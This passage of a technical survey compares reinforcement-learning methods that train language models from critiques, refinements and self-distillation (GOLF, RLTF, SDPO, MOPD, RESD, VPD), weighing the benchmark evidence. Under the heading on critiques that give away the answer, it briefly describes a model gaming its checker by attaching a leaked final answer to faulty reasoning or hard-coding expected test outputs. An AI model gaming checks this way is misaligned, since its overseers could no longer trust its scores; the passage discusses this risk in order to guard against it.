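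Richer critiques helped, but the token weighting seems to have helped more. Starting from Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5, adding one random refinement per group raised the average by 0.6 points, preferring correct refinements added 0.7, and the weighting then added 3.1. Step-by-step critiques without the weighting reached 44.0%, slightly less than a bare "incorrect" verdict with the weighting. The weighting applies only to refinements, so it can't replace them, but this comparison suggests that the critiques shouldn't get credit for the whole improvement.

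Learning from refinements during reinforcement learning also worked better than fine-tuning on them afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with GRPO until it stopped improving, then fine-tuned it on successful refinements of its remaining failures, the model reached only 43.2%.

### RLTF: training the first answer on the revised one

Rewriting can also fail because the model learns to use critiques but still needs them. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two-turn conversations, using GRPO with rewards for both answers. The model answered, received a critique from the much larger Qwen3-235B, and answered again. Its second answers improved, but its first answers were generally no better than after ordinary GRPO.

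Their method, reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), connects the second answer to the original problem. In the version called RLTF-SD, the update for each revised answer is

( reward of revised answer − baseline ) × ∇ log π( revised answer | problem )

The model wrote the revised answer with its first attempt and the critique in the prompt, but the update changes the probability of that answer given only the problem.

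#### Why the baseline comes from first answers

The usual baseline, the mean reward of the revised answers, fails when the critiques work well. Suppose one of eight first answers is correct and all the revised answers are correct. The mean revised reward is 1, so every revised answer gets an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing from them even though it solved the problem with help.

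This would happen often. If each revised answer has a 95% chance of being correct, eight of them will all be correct 66% of the time.

RLTF instead subtracts the mean reward of the first answers, here 1/8, so each correct revised answer gets an advantage of +0.875. As the first answers improve, this baseline rises and the update shrinks. If seven of eight first answers are correct, a correct revised answer gets only +0.125, and if all eight are correct, the model no longer needs the critique and a correct revised answer gets 0.

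#### Why dropping the importance weights helped

The revised answers come from a different prompt than the one the model is learning to answer. The standard correction is to multiply each update by an importance weight:

weight = π( revised answer | problem ) / π( revised answer | problem, first answer, critique )

With exact weights, the average update raises the success rate of first answers. But the weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each token in a 500-token answer is 2% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004. Most revised answers would then have almost no effect, and a rare one with a large weight could dominate the update.

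Song and colleagues applied the correction token by token and tried two ways of limiting extreme values, but training was still unstable. Leaving the weights out made training steadier and gave better results.

The drawback is bias, because the update no longer points exactly towards a higher success rate for first answers. The update makes correct revised answers more likely, in proportion to how far the first answers lag behind, and incorrect ones less likely. Fine-tuning only on the correct revised answers, as Scheurer and colleagues did with improved summaries, worked less well. It does not use the failures or adjust for how well the model already does unaided.

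#### Two meanings of self-distillation

The "SD" in RLTF-SD stands for self-distillation. Song and colleagues use the term because the model with the critique in its prompt teaches the same model without it. SDPO has the same arrangement, but the two methods use the teacher in different ways:

| | SDPO | RLTF-SD |
|---|---|---|
| Text used for training | The student's attempt | The teacher's new answer |
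| Teacher's task | Assign probabilities to existing tokens | Write an answer |
| Signal | A separate advantage for each token | One advantage for the whole answer |
| Direction of the update | Set by the teacher's probabilities | Set by the reward |

RLTF-SD gives up the dense signal and the on-policy text, but a confident teacher with a wrong answer gets no credit.

#### Predicting the critique

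A second version, RLTF-FM, trains the model to predict the critique itself. It adds this loss to the two-turn reinforcement learning:

−log π( critique | problem, attempt )

A model that rarely succeeds gets few useful rewards, but it can learn to predict the critique that comes with every failed attempt. Song and colleagues argue that this can improve its answers, even though the loss contains no correct answer, because predicting critiques develops internal representations that the model also uses when answering. Their proof covers a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of attempts.

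Accuracy on first answers, without any critique, was:

| Task | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The first three are families of puzzles. In Knights and Knaves, for example, the model has to work out which characters always lie. The mathematics results come from models trained on a DAPO problem collection.

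The gains on puzzles were very large, except on Binary Matrix, where two-turn GRPO already did well. However, the training and test puzzles were very similar. In mathematics, where the training and test problems differed more, the best version beat one-turn GRPO by only three or four points. Critiques can correct bad behavior that rewards alone don't, such as declaring every puzzle impossible.

Replacing the critiques with a statement of whether the answer was correct made RLTF-SD clearly worse, so the content of the feedback mattered. But the judge had about 30 times as many parameters as the model in training, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model's knowledge, passed on through its critiques.

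### GOLF: one prompt for many failures

Critique-GRPO and RLTF rewrite each attempt separately. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, combine the failures, since one attempt may contain a useful step that another lacks. They first tested the idea without training, on 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B had failed four times. The model wrote four refinements per problem:

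| Information in the refinement prompt | Problems solved | Refinements that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt was wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Other failed attempts | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| A critique by Qwen3-235B | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| Failed attempts and a critique | 30.4% | 17.6% |

Other failed attempts were useful even without an explanation of what was wrong with them. Adding them to a critique raised the number of problems solved by only 14 out of 500.

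GOLF turns this into a training method:

1. The model writes N attempts, with N = 8 in the main experiments.
2. A single prompt collects the failed attempts and their critiques.
3. The model writes N refinements from this prompt.
4. If the mean reward of the original attempts is below 1/N, a randomly chosen correct refinement replaces one of the failures.
5. The model trains on both groups, with separate advantages for each.

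With pass-or-fail rewards, the mean falls below 1/8 only when all eight attempts fail, in which case GRPO would make no update. Replacing one failure with a correct refinement gives the group one reward of 1 and seven of 0, so the mean becomes 0.125. The refinement gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875, and each remaining failure gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. The eight advantages still sum to zero, but the update now favours a solution that passed the check.

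GOLF weights the refinement's tokens with almost the same function as Critique-GRPO, u / (u + 0.1), but with a different input:

u = probability given the problem alone / probability given the refinement prompt

The second probability is the one the token had when the model wrote the refinement. The weight is greatest at u = 0.1, where the feedback made the token ten times as likely. SDPO would compare a similar pair of probabilities and give this token an advantage of log 10, or +2.3. GOLF uses the comparison only to set the size of the change, after the whole answer has passed the check.

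#### Learning to refine

In the fifth step, the model learns to answer from the problem alone by training on the original group, including any inserted refinement. It also trains on the refinement group, where it learns to use failed attempts and critiques. This should lead to better refinements later in training.

Ordinary GRPO does not reliably teach this second skill. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on RefineBench, which gives a model a checklist for improving its answer and passes the answer only if it meets every item. On law questions, GRPO lowered the pass rate from 49.3% to 45.1%, while GOLF raised it slightly to 50.0%. The average pass rate across biology, chemistry and law was 57.1% for GOLF and 42.8% for GRPO.

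#### Mathematics and instruction following

The main comparison used Qwen3 models that answered directly, without their reasoning mode. Averaging the three mathematics competitions and the two tests of instruction following gives:

| | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Instructions, 4B | Instructions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 36.3% | 52.6% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 51.7% | 57.2% | 58.9% | 60.2% |
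| Critique-GRPO | 52.6% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| GOLF | 54.8% | 60.3% | 62.1% | 63.1% |

GOLF beat GRPO by about three points in every column. Critique-GRPO's lead was much smaller here than in its own paper, and it disappeared in mathematics with the larger model. One likely reason is that the mathematics runs used a critique template that gives the correct answer without explaining the error, the kind that barely helped in the motivating test. Huang and colleagues averaged eight sampled answers per question, which makes a lucky result on a small test less likely.

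The critiques for instruction following came from the code that checks each constraint. For example, if an answer must contain a minimum number of different words, the critique gives the minimum and the number the answer used. These critiques are close to execution feedback, since they are accurate, specific and easy to produce. On code, where GOLF uses actual execution feedback, it did only slightly better than SDPO.

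#### Removing each source of feedback

Huang and colleagues then removed the other attempts or the critiques from the refinement prompt. They used Qwen3-8B for mathematics and instruction following, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for open-ended chat and writing, where other models acted as judges:

| Refinement prompt | Mathematics | Instructions | Chat and writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts and critiques | 60.3 | 63.1 | 48.8 |
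| One failed attempt and its critique | 58.5 | 61.8 | 42.9 |
| Failed attempts without critiques | 58.1 | 60.8 | 39.6 |

Both sources helped in all three areas, and critiques helped slightly more. The effect is clearest in chat and writing, where a judge can point out several different weaknesses. In mathematics, the paper's text gives relative drops of 6.6% and 4.9%, but the drops calculated from its listed scores are about 3.0% and 3.6%. Accuracy on AMC 2023 rose from 80.7% to 82.1% when the other attempts were removed. The case for combining failures is therefore weaker in mathematics than the text suggests.

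### The cost of writing new answers

Writing refinements takes longer than SDPO's re-scoring. GOLF writes eight refinements for every eight attempts, which doubles the number of answers generated per step. On chat tasks, it matched its GRPO baseline's final scores in about 2.2 times fewer steps, so it generated only about 10% fewer answers in total.

Extra sampling doesn't explain GOLF's higher final score, though. When Huang and colleagues gave GRPO 16 attempts per problem, its average score on five chat and writing tests rose from 38.8 to 41.1, still well below GOLF's 49.6. They ran this control only with Llama, on open-ended tasks.

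Combined prompts can also become long. In GOLF's mathematics runs, answers could be up to 6,144 tokens long and prompts were limited to 8,192. If that limit also applied to refinement prompts, two long failures would not fit, let alone eight.

Critique-GRPO limits computation by generating refinements only for groups in which every attempt fails. Zhang and colleagues found that 300 steps took 245 GPU-hours instead of 240 with Qwen2.5, and 315 instead of 296 with Qwen3-8B. These figures exclude the computation for GPT-4o's critiques, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

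### Learning from text written with help

A refinement can contain steps that the model would almost never take when given only the problem. These steps make it valuable, but too many of them can destabilize training. Zhang and colleagues tried ratios between one and seven attempts per refinement. At the lower ratios, entropy rose suddenly late in training and performance fell, so they chose seven.

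GOLF's experiments with Llama show the same danger. Inserting a refinement only when a group's rewards were low gave an average score of 49.6. Inserting the best refinement into every group gave 36.0, worse than GRPO without refinements. When the model already solves a problem sometimes, its own successes are probably better examples than an answer written from another prompt. Learning from the refinements with supervised fine-tuning instead of GOLF's reinforcement learning update also did badly, at 36.1.

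A refinement can also refer to material that the student won't see, much as models trained with OPSD sometimes mention a reference solution. GOLF's mathematics prompt therefore instructs the model not to mention the attempts or the feedback. This should remove the obvious references, but a refinement may still skip an explanation because the critique already supplied it.

#### Critiques that give away the answer

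Mathematics checkers usually compare only the final answer. If the critique states that answer, the model can attach it to faulty reasoning and earn a reward of 1. STaR had the same risk on the problems its model got wrong. GOLF's prompt tells the model not to work backwards from the answer, but the checker can't enforce this.

This risk is smaller for programs, because a refined program has to pass every test. It could still hard-code an expected output from the critique, so the feedback needs to leave out some tests.

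About half the gain from self-critique over GRPO remained when the critic couldn't see the correct answers, at least for a model that was already good at mathematics. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as its own critic, and it averaged 68.1% when the critic could see the answers, almost the same as with GPT-4o as the critic. When the model judged and critiqued its attempts without them, it reached 66.1%, compared with 63.8% for GRPO, which did use correct answers for its rewards.

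### Depending on the critic

A wrong critique can send the model towards a worse answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o redo any critique whose verdict disagreed with the automatic check. This catches wrong verdicts, but not wrong explanations that end in the right verdict. When they deliberately reversed the verdicts, entropy grew out of control and performance declined.

Checking the refinement limits the damage from a bad critique, because an answer that follows bad advice usually fails the check. But the model still has to learn when to ignore a critique. Tayal and colleagues warn that training on feedback can teach a model to follow it indiscriminately. They also note that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it reviews, especially with small models.

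A larger critic is not necessarily better. With Qwen2.5, Critique-GRPO reached 46.8% using critiques from Llama-3.1-405B, 47.1% using GPT-4o, and 48.0% using DeepCritic-7B, a much smaller model trained specifically to write critiques. The differences are small, but they suggest that training a critic can make up for its smaller size. Accuracy fell from 47.1% to 46.0% when GPT-4o wrote longer critiques, of about 2,100 tokens instead of about 700.

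#### Training the critic on test results

*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic for code alongside the coder, the model that writes the programs. The two share a frozen base model, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. For each program, the critic writes a short diagnosis and estimates the probability that the program will pass. It then learns from the test results to predict the outcome, score passing programs above failing ones, and name the type of failure.

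The critic's score also enters the coder's advantage:

advantage = A + 0.5 · ρ · S

Here A is GRPO's usual advantage, S is the critic's score for the program relative to the rest of the group, and ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results in that group. The critic has a strong influence when its scores agree well with the test results (ρ close to 1), and the update falls back to GRPO when they are unrelated (ρ near zero).

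The trained critic scored a random passing program above a random failing one 72.8% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a critic that relied on prompting alone. On six coding benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% with ExecuCritic and 44.9% with GRPO. Removing the critic's term from the advantage lowered ExecuCritic's average to 45.2%. Keeping the term but fixing ρ at 1, so that the critic's scores were trusted unconditionally, gave 46.0%.

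Part of the result comes from extra computation after training. ExecuCritic ranks several candidate programs, tests the best ones and, if they all fail, has the coder try again with a critique. Limiting it to one round lowered the average to 46.9%.

ExecuCritic's coder never rewrites a program from a critique during training, so the method lacks the main step of Critique-GRPO and GOLF. This matters most when every program in a group fails. The test results are then identical, so they have no rank correlation with the critic's scores, and the formula gives the coder nothing to learn from, even if the critic's diagnosis is good.

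## The two approaches on the same tasks

Huang and colleagues compared GOLF with SDPO on the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6. They trained Qwen3-8B with each method and used the same execution feedback for both. GOLF scored 47.71%, SDPO 47.51% and GRPO about 44.1%.

The comparison therefore tests two uses of the same test output: re-scoring a failed program and writing a new one.

### A lead of one answer

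Each score averages four answers per problem, or 524 answers in all. The percentages correspond to about 250 correct answers for GOLF, 249 for SDPO and 231 for GRPO, so GOLF leads SDPO by one answer.

Random variation is much larger than that. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of passing, a score based on 524 answers would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The actual standard error is lower because a model solves some problems every time and others never, but training also adds variation. Adhinarta and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.4 points between seeds in their LiveCodeBench runs. Huang and colleagues give one score per method, and another run could easily reverse the order.

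They also trained for 100 steps and reported the best accuracy measured during training, which inflates the scores. Suppose a method's true accuracy stayed the same over ten checkpoints, and the measurements were independent, each with a standard error of one point. The best of the ten would be about 1.5 points too high on average. A method whose scores fluctuate more gains more from this rule, so a small difference in fluctuation could produce a gap of 0.2 points.

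The models had already seen the problems, though not the final tests, so the scores don't show which method would do better on unseen problems.

The baselines are another reason for caution. Several papers have trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and SDPO and scored it on LiveCodeBench v6, including Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, which introduced a method called VPD:

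| Source | GRPO | SDPO | SDPO's lead | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | 41.2% | 48.8% | 7.6 | SDPO |
| Agrawal and colleagues, at the same sampling temperature | 41.1% | 46.7% | 5.6 | DistIL, 48.2% |
| *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* | 43.7% | 49.5% | 5.8 | MOPD, 61.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | 44.1% | 47.5% | 3.4 | GOLF, 47.7% |
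| Li and colleagues | 45.6% | 47.3% | 1.7 | VPD, 49.6% |

SDPO's score varies by almost three points between papers and GRPO's by more than four. GOLF's 47.7% is lower than SDPO's score in two of the other papers. The papers differ in details such as the number of answers per problem and the choice of checkpoint, so scores in different rows are not directly comparable.

SDPO beat GRPO in all five papers, so that result is fairly secure for problems in the training set. GOLF's lead over GRPO on code is plausible but less certain, because it is a difference of 19 answers in one comparison. The evidence suggests that GOLF and SDPO are similarly accurate on these problems, but it doesn't show which is better.

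#### Unequal amounts of generation

The two methods also used different amounts of computation, since GOLF doubles the number of generated answers and SDPO adds none.

Huang and colleagues report that GOLF was 1.5 times as sample-efficient as GRPO on code. If this figure counts training steps, as it does in their chat experiments, GOLF took fewer steps to reach the same accuracy but generated about a third more answers. They also ran a control in which the methods generated equal numbers of answers, but it did not include code or SDPO.

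If both methods were compared at the same amount of generation, SDPO would get groups of 16 attempts instead of eight. This would help it most on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that a failed attempt has a successful one in its group rises from 30% with eight attempts to 54% with 16.

#### A comparison on open-ended answers

For some tasks, no program can check the answers, so a judge grades them against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *CriPO* (2026) adds self-distillation to GRPO for such tasks. Compared with GRPO alone, it raised the average score from 61.2 to 64.1 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 69.1 to 72.4 for Qwen3-4B. The added scoring pass increased training time by about 7%.

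CriPO also outperformed RuscaRL and HeRL, which use the rubric to guide the model towards better answers during training. These two are closer to critique-based training, so the result slightly favours self-distillation. However, self-distillation without GRPO's reward did poorly in the same experiments. CriPO's success is therefore evidence for combining self-distillation with GRPO's reward, but little evidence of how SDPO alone would compare with GOLF.

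### Where the designs differ

The similar scores on code come from methods that would fail in different ways:

| | Self-distillation (SDPO) | Critique-based training (GOLF and Critique-GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Material reused | A successful attempt from the group, or test output if there is none | Failed attempts and their critiques |
| New answers | None | GOLF: one refinement per attempt. Critique-GRPO: only when the whole group fails |
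| Where the signal lands | On every token of the original attempt, including alternatives the student didn't write | On a complete refinement, which gets one advantage |
| Whole group fails | Learns from test output, if there is any | Learns if at least one refinement passes |
| Misleading feedback | Can reward wrong tokens directly | Usually leads to a refinement that fails the check |
| Weak model | Gives unreliable token rewards, and training can collapse | Writes few correct refinements, so there is little gain over GRPO |
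| Added cost per step | One scoring pass | Up to twice as many generated answers, plus any critic |

SDPO collapsed on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, while Critique-GRPO improved Qwen2.5-7B-Base. These results fit the difference in the weak-model row, but the comparison is loose because the models differ and Critique-GRPO used critiques from GPT-4o.

GOLF may also preserve more variety. Huang and colleagues measured pass@k for Qwen3-8B on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. GOLF scored above both GRPO and the untrained model at every k from 1 to 128. In other studies, self-distillation lowered pass@k at larger k, but those studies used different tasks and settings.

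Huang and colleagues point out that SDPO draws on past successes and GOLF on varied failures, and they suggest combining the two. Several methods do part of this. They keep SDPO's re-scoring but add failures, reflections or critiques to the self-teacher's prompt, which gives it more to compare.

### Successes and failures in one prompt

MOPD, the method in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, needs no critic. For each attempt, the self-teacher's prompt contains up to two successful attempts from the same group and one other failed attempt, marked as a mistake to avoid. Training then proceeds as in SDPO, with eight attempts per problem.

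The experiments varied only which attempts the prompt contained. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over eight answers was:

| Attempts in the self-teacher's prompt | LiveCodeBench v6 | Chemistry questions |
|---|---|---|
| One failure | 46.7% | 35.7% |
| One success | 49.5% | 51.9% |
| Two successes | 55.6% | 52.6% |
| One success and one failure | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Two successes and one failure | 61.8% | 74.3% |

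On code, adding a failed attempt to the prompt raised accuracy by 9.4 points when the prompt contained one successful attempt and by 6.2 points when it contained two. A failed attempt alone was less useful than a successful one alone. A likely explanation is that several attempts help the self-teacher separate important differences from incidental ones. If two correct programs use different variable names but sort in the same order, and a wrong program sorts in the opposite order, the names probably don't matter and the order does.

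Putting more attempts in the prompt did not always help. A prompt with all eight reached only about 59% on code, but 81.3% in chemistry after four hours of training.

This experiment isolates the effect of failed attempts better than most, but it doesn't test critiques, because nothing in the prompt explains the mistake. In chemistry, a prompt with one successful attempt should be equivalent to SDPO, but it scored 51.9%, while SDPO scored 62.9% in the main results. This difference is unexplained. MOPD's lead in chemistry is 22.4 points over the lower score and 11.4 points over the higher one.

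The setup describes separate training problems for mathematics but not for code. The coding runs probably trained on the same 131 problems used for evaluation, as SDPO's did, so the 61.8% result may not carry over to new problems.

The mathematics results are better evidence of performance on new problems, because Qwen3-4B trained on 57,000 problems and then took four competition tests. Averaged over the four tests, the untrained model scored 12.4%, GRPO 18.2%, SDPO 8.9% and MOPD 22.1%. Adding extra attempts to the prompt therefore raised self-distillation from well below GRPO to above it. But three quarters of MOPD's lead over GRPO came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2025.

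Adding successful and failed attempts helped less when the teacher was stronger. Ordinary on-policy distillation from Qwen3-14B brought Qwen3-4B to 60.9% on LiveCodeBench, and adding these attempts raised this only to 61.9%. When Qwen3-4B was its own teacher, SDPO reached 48.8% and MOPD 57.0%.

MOPD also measured how well the self-teacher's scores agreed with test results before training. On LiveCodeBench, a self-teacher with a successful attempt in its prompt ranked 32% of pairs of attempts correctly, and adding a failed attempt raised this to 40%. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because more than half the problems had no successful attempt, which lowered the average. So the increase is more informative than either figure.

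The longer prompts increased the time per step by 9.1% on code and 33.3% on chemistry. MOPD's programs differed more from one another in structure than SDPO's did, which suggests that showing the self-teacher several attempts does not necessarily reduce variety.

### Writing a reflection before re-scoring

The failed attempt in MOPD's prompt leaves the self-teacher to work out what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues, who tested SDPO with groups of one on financial labelling, developed a method that writes the explanation down first. In Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation (RESD), each update has four stages:

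1. The student makes one attempt at each problem, and a program returns feedback.
2. If the attempt fails, the same model writes a reflection on the likely cause and the correction.
3. The model adds general lessons from the reflection to a "playbook", a list shared across all problems. If the attempt passes, the method stores it for later use on the same problem.
4. The self-teacher re-scores the attempt with the reflection, playbook, feedback, previous attempt and any stored solution in its prompt.

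The model also labels existing playbook entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. RESD deletes entries with at least as many harmful labels as helpful ones.

One example comes from Manufactoria, a set of puzzles in an unfamiliar programming language. The program had to accept any sequence of coloured symbols containing BRBR, where B and R are two of the colours. The model's attempt failed because it referred to a part of the program it had never defined, and the reflection stated the missing syntax rule. The next attempt passed 84% of the tests but rejected sequences that began with another colour. The playbook gained a rule to skip such symbols. This fix raised the pass rate to 96% but caused an infinite loop when the input ran out. After another correction, the program passed every test.

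Each task had separate problems for training and testing. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over four answers:

| Task | Untrained | SDPO | SDPO, also training on successes | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactoria | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 35.8% |
| Simulating bouncing objects, easy | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Simulating bouncing objects, medium | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
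| Financial labelling | 39.3% | 40.9% | 50.3% | 53.7% |

SDPO apparently also had only one attempt per problem, so its self-teacher never saw another successful attempt. This matters little at the start of Manufactoria, where the solve rate was 0.4% and seven other attempts would include a success less than 3% of the time. It matters more for financial labelling, where the model already solved 39% of problems and most of RESD's lead over SDPO disappears once SDPO also trains on its successful attempts.

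#### How much comes from the reflection

Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the average share of tests passed:

| Version | Manufactoria | Financial labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Full RESD | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| Without reflections | 51.4% | 77.8% |
| Without the playbook | 60.7% | 77.4% |
| Without stored solutions | 60.2% | 78.4% |
| SDPO | 37.7% | 71.3% |

Reflections helped most on Manufactoria, where the feedback alone is not enough to learn the rules of the language. They added about one point in financial labelling. Even without reflections, RESD scored well above SDPO on both tasks, so its other components also helped.

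This experiment partly isolates the effect of written explanations. The same model wrote them, so the gain cannot have come from a stronger critic's knowledge. A control using explanations written for a different problem would show whether their content mattered or whether any similar text would have helped.

RESD's prompt also includes the failed attempt. Hübotter and colleagues found that adding the failed attempt to SDPO's prompt lowered accuracy. A reflection may make the model less likely to copy the attempt by marking parts of it as wrong, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this separately.

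RESD improved faster than GRPO early in training, even though GRPO used eight attempts per problem. Later, RESD became less stable. On the easy bouncing-object problems, its accuracy began to decline after about 60 steps. On financial labelling, its accuracy dropped sharply around step 50, mainly because answers hit the length limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest starting with RESD and switching to GRPO once successes are common.

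Writing reflections adds time, but less than generating groups of eight attempts does. On the easy bouncing-object task, SDPO took about 400 seconds per step and GRPO eventually took more than 1,200, with RESD in between.

### Finding the error by writing about it

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) suggests why written explanations help. To find a mistake, a model has to compare the attempt with a correct solution step by step. Re-scoring only predicts the next token at each position, so the model never writes out that comparison. With a critique, the comparison is written out before re-scoring begins.

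The researchers tested the idea on failed attempts at Knights and Knaves puzzles and mathematics problems. Language models marked the sentences that contained errors, and two other judgements had to confirm each error. The researchers then compared the 20 tokens after the first error with similar stretches after correct sentences in the same attempt. A useful teacher should change its predictions more after the error and lower the probability of the tokens the student wrote there.

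The results for Qwen3-1.7B are in standard deviations from the attempt's own correct stretches. The first number in each pair should be positive and the second negative:

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Puzzles: change in predictions, change for student's tokens | Hard mathematics: change in predictions, change for student's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17, +0.11 | +0.07, +0.17 |
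| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75, −0.62 | +0.78, −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16, −0.07 | +0.18, −0.07 |

The reference solution gave almost no useful signal at the error. In hard mathematics, it made the student's wrong continuation slightly more likely. The critiques improved both measures, although GPT-5.2's critiques had a much larger effect than the model's own.

This is the cleanest test of critique content. For each prompt, Maniparambil and colleagues subtracted the effect of a reference or critique taken from a different problem, to remove changes due only to format and style. The critics also saw the same reference as the teacher. But GPT-5.2 is far more capable than Qwen3-1.7B, so its critiques add reasoning ability as well as a written comparison. Qwen3-1.7B's own critiques are a fairer test, and they had only a small effect at this size. Olmo-3-32B-Think's own critiques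 had a larger effect on mathematics, but on puzzles they barely lowered the probability of the wrong tokens.

#### Pointing and explaining

Each critique contains a quotation from the attempt and a reason it is wrong. The quotation mainly helped the teacher react in the right place, and the reason helped it react in the right direction. On puzzles, the change for the student's tokens was −0.62 with both parts, −0.47 with only the reason and −0.16 with only the quotation.

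One problem asked for the residue of sin(1/z), a number that describes the function's behaviour near zero. The student answered 0 because the function has no poles, the type of singularity named in the question. GPT-5.2's critique quoted the faulty steps and explained that a residue can exist without a pole. Qwen3-1.7B's critique correctly gave the residue as 1 but quoted the student's final answer instead of the faulty step. This gave the teacher a basis for lowering the wrong answer's probability but didn't show where the reasoning failed.

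Critiques could also counter the loss of hesitation in self-distilled models. When the prompt contained a GPT-5.2 critique, a word such as "Wait" or "But" became the teacher's preferred token at 23.9% of the positions examined after errors on puzzles, compared with 7.7% after correct sentences. When the prompt contained the reference solution instead, the figure was 4.9% in both cases.

#### A small training test

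Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 puzzles with four to eight characters. Their method increases the critique's influence on the quoted sentence and the following 50 tokens, and uses only the part of the signal that corrects the student. They tested the model on larger puzzles with nine to 11 characters:

| Training method | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9% |
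| GRPO with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 56.4% |
| RLCSD | 56.7% |
| RLCSD with self-written critiques | 59.3% |
| RLCSD with critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6% |

RLCSD combines GRPO with a self-teacher, so comparing the last three rows tests what critiques add to an existing form of self-distillation. GPT-5 mini's critiques raised accuracy on the larger puzzles by 3.9 points, or about 12 of the 300 puzzles. On puzzles of the original sizes, accuracy rose only from 74.5% to 75.4% with GPT-5 mini's critiques, and fell from 74.5% to 73.5% with self-written ones.

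The training test doesn't isolate the effect of the critique as well as the analysis of individual errors does, because adding a critique also gave extra weight to a short stretch of the attempt. None of the compared runs added that weight with an unrelated critique. The experiment also has no SDPO baseline.

These runs critiqued failures only in groups that also contained a success, which came to about 16 to 18 of the 128 attempts per step. A separate pilot used four puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed in all 64 attempts. GRPO solved one during training, and the critique-based version solved two of the other three. With four puzzles and one seed, this shows only that learning is possible from a group in which every attempt failed.

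Generating critiques took 6% of the time per step when the model wrote its own, and about a fifth when GPT-5 mini wrote them. All the critics were given a correct solution, so the time and quality might differ on tasks where none is available.

### Training the teacher as well

A critique is useful only if the self-teacher can use it to produce better probabilities, and SDPO never trains this skill directly. Li and colleagues argue that the signal weakens as the student improves, because the feedback adds less to what the student already knows.

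Their method, Variational Policy Distillation (VPD), trains the self-teacher to distinguish passing from failing attempts. It first gives every attempt a score:

score = β · log( probability of attempt with feedback / probability without feedback )

The positive number β sets the scale. Training then minimises

−log σ( score of passing attempt − δ ) − log σ( δ − score of failing attempt )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a number into a probability, and δ is the midpoint between the average scores of passing and failing attempts. If the scores average 2 for passing attempts and 0 for failing ones, δ is 1. A passing attempt with a score of 2 then contributes 0.31 to the loss, compared with 0.69 if its score equalled δ. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the scores of passing and failing attempts apart.

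VPD makes five SDPO-style student updates after each teacher update. The student and teacher share weights, so training the teacher also changes the student.

Li and colleagues tested two types of feedback on science questions. One was a successful attempt from the same group, and the other was the model's own critique of its failed attempts. Average accuracy in four sciences was:

| Model | SDPO, successful attempts | SDPO, self-critiques | VPD, successful attempts | VPD, self-critiques |
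|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.3% | 67.5% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4% | 74.9% | 77.2% | 78.1% |

Replacing successful attempts with critiques changed accuracy by −2.3 to +1.2 points. Training the teacher, while keeping the type of feedback the same, raised accuracy by 2.7 to 8.0 points. The gain therefore came mainly from training the teacher, which also includes the test result in the loss. On LiveCodeBench, where the feedback was test output, VPD beat SDPO by 2.3 points.

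VPD's advantage over GRPO depended on how often it updated the teacher. With Qwen3-1.7B and successful attempts, VPD reached 70.2% accuracy when it updated the teacher after every student update, 74.3% after every five and 69.3% after every ten. GRPO scored 69.8%, so VPD had a clear lead only at the chosen setting of five.

Training the teacher increased total running time by 30% to 55%. It delayed SDPO's collapse on a base model and on mathematics, but GRPO did better in both settings. Li and colleagues suggest that imprecise feedback is especially harmful in mathematics because one wrong step can invalidate a derivation.

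### Improving the prompt between rounds of training

RESD's playbook carries lessons from one problem to another, but the self-teacher needs them in its prompt. *On-Policy Self-Distillation via Prompt Optimization* introduces SDPRO, which searches for generally useful instructions and then trains the model to work without them.

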